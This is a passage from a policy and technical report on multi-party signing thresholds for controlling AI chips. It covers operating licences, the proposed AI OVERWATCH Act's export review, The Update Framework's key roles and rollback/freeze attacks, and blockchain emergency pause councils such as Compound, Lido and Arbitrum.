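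Signing services will also fail sometimes. If each state's service is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, a group that needs all five signatures can't issue licences for about 18 days a year. A group that needs any three of the five can't issue them for about five minutes a year. Petrie recommends that licences last long enough to allow time to restore communications, for example several days. Licences of that length would also cover many technical failures, but they delay a deliberate shutdown by just as long. A sample licence in Petrie's firmware design allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

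Drafters can give a ruleset one signing threshold for tightening restrictions and another for loosening them. A licence has only one threshold, which determines both how many signatures keep a chip running and how many refusals disable it.

The embedded off-switch, as Petrie describes it, could not apply a rule that required one signature to renew a running chip's licence and three to restart a chip that the states had shut down. Its allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off, so the circuit can't distinguish a chip that the states refused to license from one that a technician switched off for maintenance. The states would have to keep their own record of which chips they had shut down and trust each other to respect it.

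### One owner or every owner

Aarne and Petrie call operating licences a discretionary mechanism, because the issuer can restrict particular users more or less arbitrarily. A ruleset binds all users equally and predictably. It can still be unfair, but its signers must write the restriction down and apply it to every chip that fits the description, including their friends' chips.

A government that wants to silence a critical news site could disable the chips of the site's AI provider by leaving its licence renewal request unanswered. Other chip owners would lose nothing and might not notice. The provider might not know whether it was being punished or its request was only delayed. This is a good reason to require more states to agree before disabling one owner's chips than before tightening a rule for everyone.

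The danger is greatest if only the government of the country where the chip operates can license it. Aarne and Petrie note that this could help control malicious use but would also give the government substantially more power over individual users. If any one of five states could sign, the news site's provider could ask a foreign government for a licence. Many governments would find this hard to accept, since a rival could also license chips they had good reason to disable.

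Designers could also limit what a refusal does. A region lock, which Aarne and Petrie describe as less open to abuse, makes a chip stop unless it can verify that it is close enough to an authorised server. Whoever runs the servers can choose where chips work, but can't treat two owners in the same place differently. Unlicensed chips could also keep running at reduced capacity, so that a refusal slows an owner's work without stopping all of it.

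Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular AI models or approved workloads. The signers could then refuse to license a dangerous model without stopping the owner's other work. But they could also block a model because they disliked its answers, so there would still be a case for requiring broad agreement.

### Foster's licensing plan

Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives and a former particle physicist who has designed chips, wants to make licences compulsory. In May 2025 Reuters reported that he was planning a bill that would direct US regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping them from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, the start-up block would be significantly harder to build than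 the tracking. Foster left the details to later discussions with chip and module makers.

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored, would help locate chips but could not disable them, as Infobae points out. Foster returned to licensing in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, saying he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). A chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. His party will be in a stronger position by then, having won control of both chambers of Congress in November.

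Neither Newsroom America nor Infobae reports who would issue these licences, how many signatures each would need, or how long it would last. They also don't say whether an unlicensed chip would stop computing or only lose its connection to other machines. The 2025 plan relied on US regulators and on export-control licences, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers. If the new bill follows that model, one US agency could disable a covered chip anywhere in the world by not renewing its licence, which would be a 1-of-1 threshold.

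Industry groups' reported criticism has so far focused on the chip bills already before Congress and does not address who should issue operating licences. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster replied in the November interview that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could implement the requirements, though they never put this in writing and the company has not confirmed it. Even if he is right, the ability to track a chip does not show that a secure licence check is feasible.

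The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* reports that another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, argues that the pending measures could undermine US competitiveness and complicate export control policy. Industry executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* fear that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals. Foreign buyers would probably worry more about a licence that Washington could decline to renew than about tracking.

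Sharing the keys with other countries might reassure them but would be hard to reconcile with the bill's purpose. Suppose Malaysia asked for a key to license chips on its territory. If either country's signature were enough to license a chip, the US could no longer stop a smuggled chip that Malaysia was willing to license. If both signatures were necessary, the US would keep that power, and Malaysia would gain only the ability to switch off chips in its own data centres by refusing to sign.

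## A US bill that makes loosening chip exports harder than tightening them

The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the government refuse an export of advanced AI chips to China on its own authority, but require it to notify Congress and wait before allowing one. The bill covers sales, not firmware or signing keys, and can't change what a chip runs once a buyer has it. But it would give more parties a say in loosening a restriction than in tightening one.

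Exports are also harder to reverse than firmware updates. Key holders who raise a training cap can lower it again in the next update, but the US can't recall a chip from a data centre in Beijing. This is a reason to require more agreement before loosening export rules than before loosening a ruleset.

### One department decides in both directions

Under current law, the Commerce Department can block or allow exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has done both. The administration announced a ban on sales of NVIDIA's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed it a few months later. In December it announced that it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200, and in January 2026 Commerce replaced its presumption of denial for that chip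 with case-by-case review.

By 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips from NVIDIA and its US competitor AMD for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In November, Commerce tightened its rules again to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. None of these decisions needed a vote in Congress, so the signing threshold was 1-of-1 for both loosening and tightening.

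### The chips and countries covered

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in December 2025. The bill covers data-centre chips that exceed any of several limits on computing power or data transfer. One limit is a "total processing performance" of 4,800, a score calculated under US export rules from a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. Every export of such a chip to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro would need its own licence, as would every export to a company elsewhere whose parent company is headquartered in one of those countries.

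In June 2026 Mast offered a revised version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It splits the chips into two groups:

- "Covered" chips, such as the H200, need a licence, which Commerce can issue after notifying Congress.
- "Restricted" chips score 21,000 or more, or first went on the market after 1 January 2026 and score at least 4,800. Commerce must refuse every licence for them. NVIDIA's top Blackwell chips are in this group.

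Khawam explains that the 2026 date is meant to stop chipmakers from designing new products just below the upper limit, as NVIDIA did with the H20 under earlier rules.

The revised version no longer names Venezuela, but it lets the Secretary of State alone add countries from an existing export-control list. Removing China, however, would take a new Act of Congress.

Other parts of the bill don't favour tightening so clearly. Two years after the administration submits a required AI strategy, Commerce could change the technical limits if an interagency committee approves by majority vote. Commerce would also have to consult Congress at least 30 days in advance and find that the change wouldn't harm national security. These steps apply whether the change brings more or fewer chips under the bill. The bill also loosens some existing rules by exempting trusted US companies from some licence requirements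 for chips they keep under their control in most other countries.

### Thirty days' notice

Before approving a licence for covered chips, Commerce would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, along with the buyer's name, the number of chips and several certifications. Commerce would then have to wait 30 days, during which Congress could block the export by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval.

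Suppose Commerce wants to license 50,000 H200s for a Chinese cloud company and notifies the committees on 1 March. It can't issue the licence before 31 March. It could instead refuse the application on 1 March without telling Congress.

The certifications may be a greater obstacle than the wait. In the June version, Commerce must certify that the US government has no information indicating that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The approvals up to May included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and Lau and colleagues report that both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Officials would struggle to certify that either company meets the requirement. But the administration writes its own certifications, and if it made a doubtful one, the committees' main remedy would be to seek a resolution.

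Under the bill, a joint resolution counts only if it becomes law within 30 days of the notice. That requires the president to sign it or let it become law without his signature, or Congress to override his veto. Since the Constitution gives the president ten days, excluding Sundays, to consider a measure, both houses would need to pass the resolution in under three weeks to leave time for an override.

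The June version extends the notice to 60 days for applications submitted between 10 July and 7 September, which covers the summer recess, but keeps the 30-day limit for enacting a resolution. If the text is read literally, members get an extra month to study a sale but no extra time to stop it under this procedure.

### The votes needed to stop a licence

A president whose administration wants to issue a licence would probably veto a resolution against it. Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house, which is 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everyone votes. The president can therefore save the licence with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

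Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the Congress that meets in January 2027. Even if they all opposed a licence, they would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, so that might be possible, but Republicans who support a review procedure may be less willing to vote against their own president over a particular sale.

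Mast's original bill gave these resolutions an expedited route through the Senate and priority in the House. The licensing section of the June version has no such clause. Without one, congressional leaders could defeat a resolution by not scheduling a vote before its 30-day deadline.

Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), in April 2026. It keeps the notice, the certifications and the 30-day wait but does not provide for a resolution of disapproval. Congress could still pass an ordinary law to block a sale, as it can today, and would need the same two-thirds vote to override a veto.

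In all three versions, a president with the support of just over a third of one house can get a covered chip licensed. The bill makes licensing slower and more public, and requires officials to give written reasons, but it doesn't give Congress a veto.

### What happened with arms sales

The review procedure comes from US law on arms sales. Since 1976 the executive has had to notify Congress before major sales, usually 30 days ahead, and Congress has been able to pass a resolution against them. To block a sale, Congress has to pass legislation and be able to override a presumed veto, according to *Arms Sales* (2019) by the Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to members of Congress. The 2007 edition adds that a recess doesn't pause the 30-day period.

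The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* counts 274 resolutions of disapproval introduced since Congress amended the law in 1974. Of these, 102 were joint resolutions and 172 were concurrent resolutions, which don't go to the president. *Arms Sales* (Kerr, 2024) states that Congress has never blocked a proposed sale with a joint resolution.

This record is strong evidence that the formal vote rarely stops a determined president. Review may still have an effect, because the executive can change or abandon a sale before formally notifying Congress. According to Khawam, the State Department shows proposed sales to the relevant committees in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a committee's chair or its most senior opposition member places a "hold", the department generally doesn't send the notice. Either of them can therefore informally delay a sale, while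 stopping it by formal vote would take two-thirds of both houses.

A hold works only if the executive respects it. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The AI OVERWATCH Act doesn't provide for holds either, and Khawam doubts that the custom would develop under an administration that opposes the bill's purpose. Without holds, congressional review would mainly delay chip exports.

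Delay can still help if opponents of a sale need time to organise. Kerr notes that Congress can pass a law against an arms sale at any point until delivery. Chip deliveries can also be slow. None of the 880,000 chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May, and NVIDIA later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The bill would also cancel existing licences for the countries it covers and block new ones until 14 days after the administration submits its AI strategy.

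### When silence means refusal

A stricter proposal would reverse the default, so that exports are blocked if Congress does nothing. The *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025*, which Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in August 2025, would bar exports of advanced AI chips to China unless the Commerce Secretary approved them and Congress enacted a joint resolution of approval. According to Congress.wiki, each shipment would need its own resolution, with narrow exceptions such as humanitarian uses and the needs of US embassies.

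The parties are the same as in Mast's procedure, but a president can't use a veto to allow an export that Congress hasn't approved. The table compares the rules for an export to China that the president wants.

| Rule | If Congress does nothing | What Congress needs to do to stop the export |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | The export can go ahead | Pass a law, with two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes it |
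| AI OVERWATCH Act, covered chips | The export can go ahead after 30 days | The same |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, restricted chips | The export remains barred | Nothing |
| Resolution of approval | The export remains barred | Nothing, since either house can withhold approval |

Giroti (2026), in *Made in the U.S.A*, proposes resolutions of approval for arms exports as well. This would give Congress more power, but Congress often fails to act because it is busy or divided, so an export that most members consider harmless could fail because they didn't find time to vote on it.

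The ban on restricted chips creates a similar problem. Khawam warns that a ban written into law can persist through inertia after the reasons for it have gone. He sees a strong case for reviewing these exports one by one instead, with informal holds and no emergency waiver. He also concedes it is hard to imagine an emergency in which the US would need to send advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

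Whether inaction keeps the restrictions in place depends on how long the ban lasts. News reports describe it as lasting two years in one version and 18 months in another, but in the June House text it has no end date. After two years, Commerce gains the power to redefine which chips are restricted, but if nobody acts, the ban continues. If the final law let the ban lapse after 18 months, inaction would loosen the rules.

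### The sponsors, the White House and NVIDIA

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast argues that Congress should oversee sales of advanced AI chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales". FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, claims in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

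David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI policy when the committee voted, objected that the bill would limit the president's authority. He also argued that the US gains leverage when Chinese AI runs on American chips, and that restrictions help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei win customers. If he is right, the government needs to be able to loosen restrictions quickly when they start to backfire.

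The administration later helped with parts of the bill. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that it gave technical assistance on a change allowing the White House to add countries. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that in November the administration contributed provisions against Chinese use of US chips in overseas data centres, though it had not endorsed the bill. Both changes extend the restrictions or the president's power to extend them, so they don't address Sacks's objection to sharing control over loosening.

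Laura Loomer, a conservative activist quoted in Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), objected instead that Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries could "greenlight" chip sales to China if his party won the House. The bill doesn't give him that power, because a resolution under it can only prohibit a sale.

NVIDIA and AMD lobbied the administration in September 2026 to get the provisions removed from the defence bill. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* summarises their argument that overly broad restrictions could speed up China's development of its own chips and reduce US companies' access to the Chinese market. Both companies would profit from that access. When NVIDIA announced its location-tool requirement on 30 November, it also signalled it was open to supporting limits on exports to US adversaries.

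### The defence bill on 3 December 2026

The bill's sponsors have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, and chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. These requirements would add conditions to exports but wouldn't change who can loosen the rules. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

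All three measures were in the Senate's version of the defence bill by November. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them in the final package, which negotiators were preparing from the House and Senate versions. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that this was the last approval needed from congressional leaders and committee chairs. Before the measures could become law, negotiators still had to publish the text, both houses had to pass it, and the president had to sign it. A year earlier, NVIDIA and the White House had successfully lobbied to remove a similar chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence package.

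Including the bill in the defence package makes a veto less likely. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says that Trump wants more military spending and would have to sign almost anything in the package. Congress may therefore be able to impose the new rules without the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. It couldn't easily block a single export licence this way, because a defence bill comes only once a year and the licence review lasts 30 days.

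Eastland's sources said the three measures had changed little, but she doesn't specify whether the final text includes the joint resolution of disapproval. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a July summary of the Senate's version from Sen. Jim Banks' office, lists certifications to Congress but no such resolution. If negotiators follow that version, Congress will learn about proposed exports in advance but have no special procedure for stopping them.

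## The Update Framework: separate keys and thresholds for separate jobs

The AI OVERWATCH Act would add extra steps before officials could loosen a restriction, and would rely on those officials to follow them. A device that receives software updates can check for itself whether the right people approved each one. The Update Framework (TUF), an open standard for signing updates, lets a device require more signatures for some actions than others. Its developers began work in late 2009. They built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software.

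TUF is relevant because software projects already use it to give one group several signing powers with different thresholds. No AI chip is known to use it for a ruleset.

### Four roles

TUF divides signing among four roles. Each role has its own keys and threshold, and devices trust it to sign only one kind of file. The table shows the roles at Sigstore, a project that helps developers sign open-source software. Sigstore uses TUF to deliver the certificates and public keys that people need to check those signatures.

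| Role | What it signs | Keys at Sigstore | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and thresholds of all four roles | Five offline keys | 3 of 5 |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of approved files | The same five offline keys | 3 of 5 |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | One online key | 1 of 1 |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot | One online key | 1 of 1 |

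An online key is on a server that can sign automatically. An offline key is kept disconnected, in Sigstore's case on a small hardware token, and someone has to fetch it to sign anything. According to CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021), Sigstore chose its five key holders from different companies and regions and had them create their keys on a live stream. The thresholds come from Sigstore's playbook for signing events and an older copy of its *root-signing* documentation. Kukkonen's *Rewriting root-signing* (2024) reports that the project had rewritten its signing process by late 2024, so some details may have changed.

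The Update Framework specification sets out the order in which a device checks for an update:

1. It looks for a newer root file, which tells it whose signatures to trust.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature, version number and expiry date.
3. It downloads the snapshot and compares it with the timestamp file.
4. It downloads the targets list and checks that it is the version named in the snapshot.
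5. It downloads the update and compares its size and hash with the targets list.

The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining files that were never current at the same time. Without it, an attacker could pair an old ruleset on a chip with new firmware that no longer enforces it properly.

The roles sign at very different rates. In *PEP 458*, Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues (2013) designed a TUF system for the Python Package Index, the main public collection of Python software. Administrators would sign with the root and targets keys once a year, while a server might issue new timestamps every minute. The root file would expire after a year and the timestamp after a day. The design had not gone into production by 2024, according to EuroPython's *It's happening TUF joins PyPI Warehouse* (2024). A deployment at Thomson Reuters (2026) has similar lifetimes. On 9 June 2026, its root file had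 almost a year left before it expired and its timestamp had about a week.

### Changing the keys and thresholds

The root role can replace any key and change any threshold, including its own. A device accepts a new root file only if enough key holders listed in the old file and enough listed in the new file have signed it. In The Update Framework's example, a group raises its root threshold from two to three, so the new file needs at least two signatures from the old keys and at least three from the new ones.

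The old signatures stop outsiders from appointing themselves. The new signatures show that enough of the incoming holders have working keys, so the group can't hand control to keys that nobody can use. One signature can count towards both totals if the same key is in both files. In July 2022, a new person took over from one of Sigstore's five original key holders. Any three of the four who stayed could have met a threshold of three in both files.

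A device that has missed several changes has to check every root file in turn, so that each group of key holders vouches for the next. This solves a problem with Petrie's embedded off-switch, whose circuit would go on accepting the original signers for as long as the chip worked. A chip using TUF stops trusting departed key holders once it has installed the new root file. A chip that missed the change, perhaps because it spent two years in a warehouse, still trusts them. If enough of them kept their keys, they could sign a false successor to the old root file and show it to that chip before it sees the real one.

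Whoever controls the root role indirectly controls every other role. If changing the root file took fewer signatures than loosening a ruleset, a small group could lower the loosening threshold and then loosen the ruleset. The root threshold must therefore be at least as high as the highest threshold it can rewrite. If different people hold the keys for different roles, it also matters who they are, because three rival governments may be harder to bring together than five companies from one country.

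TUF allows any combination of thresholds, and not every deployment follows this rule. Sigstore requires three signatures for both root and targets. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1* requires at least two for root and one for targets. Foundries.io, which provides an update service for connected devices, defaults to one signature for root and two for files sent to production devices, according to its documentation page *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*. Unless customers raise the root threshold, one root key holder can replace the keys that are supposed to provide the second signature.

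There is also a case for setting the root threshold higher than all the others. If five of seven holders can both loosen a ruleset and change the root file, they can remove the other two. A root threshold of six would let the five loosen the rules but not expel anyone. Requiring all seven would be dangerous, because if one key were lost, the group could not replace any key, including the lost one. Once the root file expired, devices would reject every later update. Under Sigstore's threshold, the group can lose two keys and still appoint replacements.

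Theft of enough root keys to meet the threshold is worse. The specification warns that safe recovery would be nearly impossible, since attackers could already have installed malicious software. Software owners can at least reinstall from a trusted copy, but if the stolen keys controlled a million chips, the key holders might have to replace the chips.

### Rollback and freeze attacks

The Update Framework's *Security* defines a rollback attack as presenting a device with files older than those it has already received. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting files the device has already received, so the device does not detect that newer ones are available.

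On an AI chip, the attacker could be the owner. Suppose release 41 caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations and release 42 lowers the cap to 10²⁵. Trying to reinstall release 41 after installing release 42 would be a rollback attack, and keeping release 42 from ever reaching the chip would be a freeze attack.

TUF uses version numbers to protect against rollback, as chips with rollback protection do. Expiry dates also protect a device that has been offline and never saw the newer version, because the old signed files will have expired by the time someone presents them.

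Expiry dates help against a freeze, which version numbers can't reveal because release 41 is the newest one the chip has seen. Sigstore's older documentation gives its timestamp a lifetime of two weeks. Someone who controls the download server but has no keys can replay the last timestamp until it expires, after which the device can detect that it may be missing an update.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular renewals heartbeats. It describes them as by far the most controversial part of the framework and says they address a fairly narrow threat. The threat would be much broader for AI chips, because every owner who disliked a new restriction would have a reason to hide it from the chip.

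TUF lets the device's maker decide what happens after an expiry. An ordinary computer can keep running its current software and warn its user. Unlike a compute freeze, a TUF freeze therefore keeps a device working, but on old software, even though the key holders have signed a newer version.

A designer could make the chip lock when its timestamp expired, so that a TUF freeze would also stop the chip from computing. With Sigstore's arrangement, whoever controlled the single timestamp key could then stop every chip by switching off the server. The low threshold is safe at Sigstore partly because an expired timestamp doesn't switch anything off.

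Seven timestamp keys with a threshold of one would make such a shutdown much harder, since all seven holders would have to refuse to sign. But any one of them could keep certifying release 41 as current, much as a single bloc could secretly extend old rules in the flexHEG scheme. The snapshot has its own expiry date, so if renewing it took four signatures, a lone holder could hide release 42 only until the existing snapshot expired.

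Someone who stole an online key could also mount a fast-forward attack, signing a file with an enormous version number so that the device rejects genuine updates as rollbacks. To recover, the root holders replace the stolen key, and the device deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, along with the false version numbers. A chip that recorded version numbers in one-way fuses couldn't reset them, so a single malicious release might block every later repair or loosening.

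TUF protects users who want genuine updates, and it gives them considerable control over the checks. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend an option for switching verification off, with a deliberately long name so that users understand the risk. The specification lists a mode for devices whose clocks are wrong as an open question. On an AI chip, an owner could use either feature to escape a restriction. The checks and the clock would have to be in hardware that the owner couldn't alter, as in the guarantee processor Aarne and Petrie propose.

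### Patch keys that can't change policy

The targets role can delegate the approval of some files to another set of keys with its own threshold. Sigstore, for example, lets npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, sign its own key list through a delegated role. TUF identifies delegated files by their location, so the npm role can sign for a file in the folder registry.npmjs.org but not for Sigstore's own certificates.

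An AI chip could use delegation to keep routine patches separate from policy. Suppose seven key holders set these thresholds:

| Act | Signatures needed |
|---|---|
| Change the root file | 6 of 7 |
| Approve a file in the "rules" folder | 5 of 7 |
| Approve a file in the "repairs" folder | 2 of 7 |

Two holders could then repair a memory error within hours, but the chip would reject their signatures on a new training cap. If the two misused this power, the other five could withdraw it by signing a new targets list. The two holders would use separate keys for repairs, because a key kept ready for urgent work is easier to steal.

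Low thresholds for frequent acts are safe only if the keys used for them can't authorise anything else. TUF's snapshot and timestamp keys meet this condition reasonably well. Someone who stole both could hide updates for a time but couldn't make a device accept a new file. The specification therefore forbids keeping keys online for any role that devices ultimately trust for the files they install.

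The design for the Python Package Index relaxes that rule. Developers expect their packages to be available immediately, so an online key signs every package, snapshot and timestamp. Kuppusamy and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't protect users if attackers break into the index itself, and they leave a stronger version, in which developers sign their own packages, to a later proposal. The root and targets keys would be offline in both versions, but that wouldn't stop a thief with the online key from signing a malicious package. Key holders for AI chips would also be tempted to let an online key approve more kinds of file because it is convenient.

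The chip also needs to limit what firmware from each folder can do. If firmware from the "repairs" folder controlled the counter that counts a training run's operations, two key holders could leave the cap at 10²⁶ and issue a "repair" that made the counter miss nine operations out of ten. The chip's hardware would have to prevent repaired components from changing the counter or bypassing the rules, and any patch to the enforcement code would need the five signatures required for a rule change.

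### Uptane's two repositories

Uptane adapts TUF for cars, which contain many small computers called electronic control units. It divides authority between two repositories, or collections of signed files. The image repository contains the software images that the carmaker and its suppliers have approved. The director repository specifies which of those images each car should install. Under full verification, a control unit checks both repositories and installs an image only if they agree.

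In an example from Uptane's standard, a supplier finishes new software for a brake controller, signs it and delivers it to the carmaker, which adds it to the image repository and updates the inventory database. The director can then assign the software to the right cars. The director needs online keys because it makes these choices car by car. Someone who stole those keys could send a car approved software that was wrong for it, but couldn't install their own software on a control unit that checks both repositories.

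Key holders could divide power over AI chips in a similar way. Five of seven might approve two rulesets in advance, one with a cap of 10²⁶ operations and an emergency version with a cap of 10²⁵. A smaller group in the director's position could then switch chips to the emergency ruleset within minutes, roughly the speed Dalrymple wanted, but could not create a stricter one. It could switch them back just as quickly, unless the designers required more signatures for that. It could also apply the emergency ruleset to only one company's chips, the same power over individual owners that makes operating licences open to abuse.

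The division works only on units that check both repositories. Some units are too limited for this and check only a single signature from the director. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* says that such a unit has no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key, because it doesn't process root files. A weak component in an AI chip could likewise undo the division if it had access to the rules.

### Files whose meaning TUF ignores

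TUF can require different signatures for different files, but it doesn't examine what the files do. Its specification describes them as "opaque to the framework". If the ruleset is a single file, an update that raises the cap to 10²⁷ operations and one that lowers it to 10²⁵ need the same signatures.

Designers could create one folder for tightening updates, with a threshold of three, and another for loosening updates, with a threshold of five. TUF would check that three holders had signed a file in the first folder, but not whether the file raised the cap. The targets list can include extra information about each file, such as the label "tightening", but TUF doesn't check whether the label is true.

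A participant in a discussion thread on *PEP 458* raised the same limit for software, objecting that the proposal would neither prevent nor identify malicious packages that somebody had published legitimately. For AI chips, someone would have to decide whether an update tightened restrictions, loosened them or was a harmless patch before TUF could apply the right threshold.

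## Blockchain emergency councils: quick to pause, slow to release

A device doesn't need to determine what an update does if a group with a low signing threshold can take only one action, such as stopping a process. Some blockchain projects give a small committee this kind of power. A blockchain is a shared public record of transactions, and a smart contract is a program on it that can hold and move money. In many large projects, holders of a special token vote on changes to the contracts and together form a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO).

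Token holders in a DAO take days or weeks to vote, while a thief who finds a flaw in a contract can empty it in minutes. Projects that hold large sums therefore let a committee act first and leave lasting decisions to the token holders. The committee usually controls a multisig, an account whose transactions require signatures from a set number of committee members.

### Compound's pause guardian

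Compound is a lending service where users deposit cryptocurrency to earn interest or borrow against it. According to OpenZeppelin (2019), a security firm that reviewed its code, Compound wanted every change by its administrators to take at least two days, so that users could leave before a harmful change took effect. But the delay would also have prevented honest administrators from shutting down a faulty function in time, so Compound added an emergency role, the "pause guardian", that could act without waiting.

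In the current version, Compound III, the guardian can pause deposits, transfers, withdrawals, the takeover of failing loans and the sale of seized collateral. Holders of the COMP token choose the guardian and can replace it by vote. According to Compound, the current guardian is a community multisig. To start a vote, a proposer needs the backing of 25,000 COMP.

According to OpenZeppelin, the 2019 guardian could restart functions instantly as well as pause them. A guardian with both powers can quickly correct a false alarm, but it alone decides how long a pause lasts, and a thief who stole its keys could switch a dangerous function back on. To make release slower than the pause, designers have to reserve the restart power for a token vote. A contributor to *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a discussion among developers, suggests a compromise in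 which any one member can pause but at least two must sign to resume.

Compound's pause doesn't expire, so if nobody acts, the functions stay off.

### Lido's GateSeal

Lido pools its users' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and locks it up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. Users who want their ether back join a withdrawal queue. A committee can pause this queue and some related functions through a contract called GateSeal. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* lists the committee's signing threshold as three of six.

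Lido's *GateSeal* sets out three limits on the committee:

- It can use each GateSeal only once.
- An unused GateSeal expires within a year.
- A pause can last at most 14 days.

Lido's contracts restart by themselves because they record when the pause ends, whereas an ordinary pausable contract records only whether it is paused. Someone who stole three of the six keys could therefore delay withdrawals for 14 days, or less if a DAO vote restarted the contracts sooner. The proposal *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* uses this limit to argue that the committee should have the power to pause even though it might act on a false alarm.

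Token holders can vote to extend a pause. Lido later added Dual Governance, which lets people with ether in Lido delay the token holders' decisions, so a vote might now take longer than the pause. During such a delay, a contract called the ResealManager can make the temporary pause last until the DAO lifts it, but the committee can't do this by itself.

The last GateSeal on Lido's list was due to expire on 3 December 2026. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes a permanent successor. A committee can pause each contract assigned to it once, and can't pause that contract again until a DAO vote restores its power to do so. It can't choose the length of the pause or end it early. It must also send a signal at least once a year to prove that it can still act, or it loses its authority.

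CircuitBreaker fixes a flaw in the single-use rule. Four Pillars, a research firm, gives the example of a GateSeal that covers eight contracts. If the committee paused two of them and then found that the other six were also in danger, it could not pause those six, because the GateSeal had already been used.

Lido lets any single member of another committee halt new deposits after detecting an attack, so one honest member can stop a colluding supermajority. Halting deposits leaves existing users' money where it is, but a single government with the power to halt AI chips could do much more damage.

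### Arbitrum's Security Council

The Arbitrum One network processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum but relies on Ethereum for security. Holders of its ARB token elect a 12-member Security Council. Any nine members can change the network's core contracts immediately, so any four can block a change by not signing. Unlike Lido's committee, which can only pause, the council can restrict users, lift restrictions or repair code.

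Under the Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP 6* (2023), elections replaced six of the twelve members every six months. In 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed a change that lengthened members' terms.

The council used its power in April 2026, after a thief stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, another Ethereum project. Part of the money had reached an address on Arbitrum One, and the council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71.1 million, from there to an address the thief couldn't use. Its notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), gives the time as 11:26 pm Eastern on 21 April, but the correct date must be 20 April, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 am on the 21st.

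The freeze had three steps, and the council combined them into a single operation:

1. It replaced the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could impersonate any sender.
2. It used this version to send the ether away in the thief's name.
3. It restored the original contract.

Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reports that nine members voted in favour after hours of debate, and infers that the council was divided. But nine was also the number required, so the other three may not have needed to sign. The council acted about two days after the theft began on the Saturday. That was much faster than a full vote, but a thief who moved the money sooner would have escaped.

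### Forty-nine days to release the money

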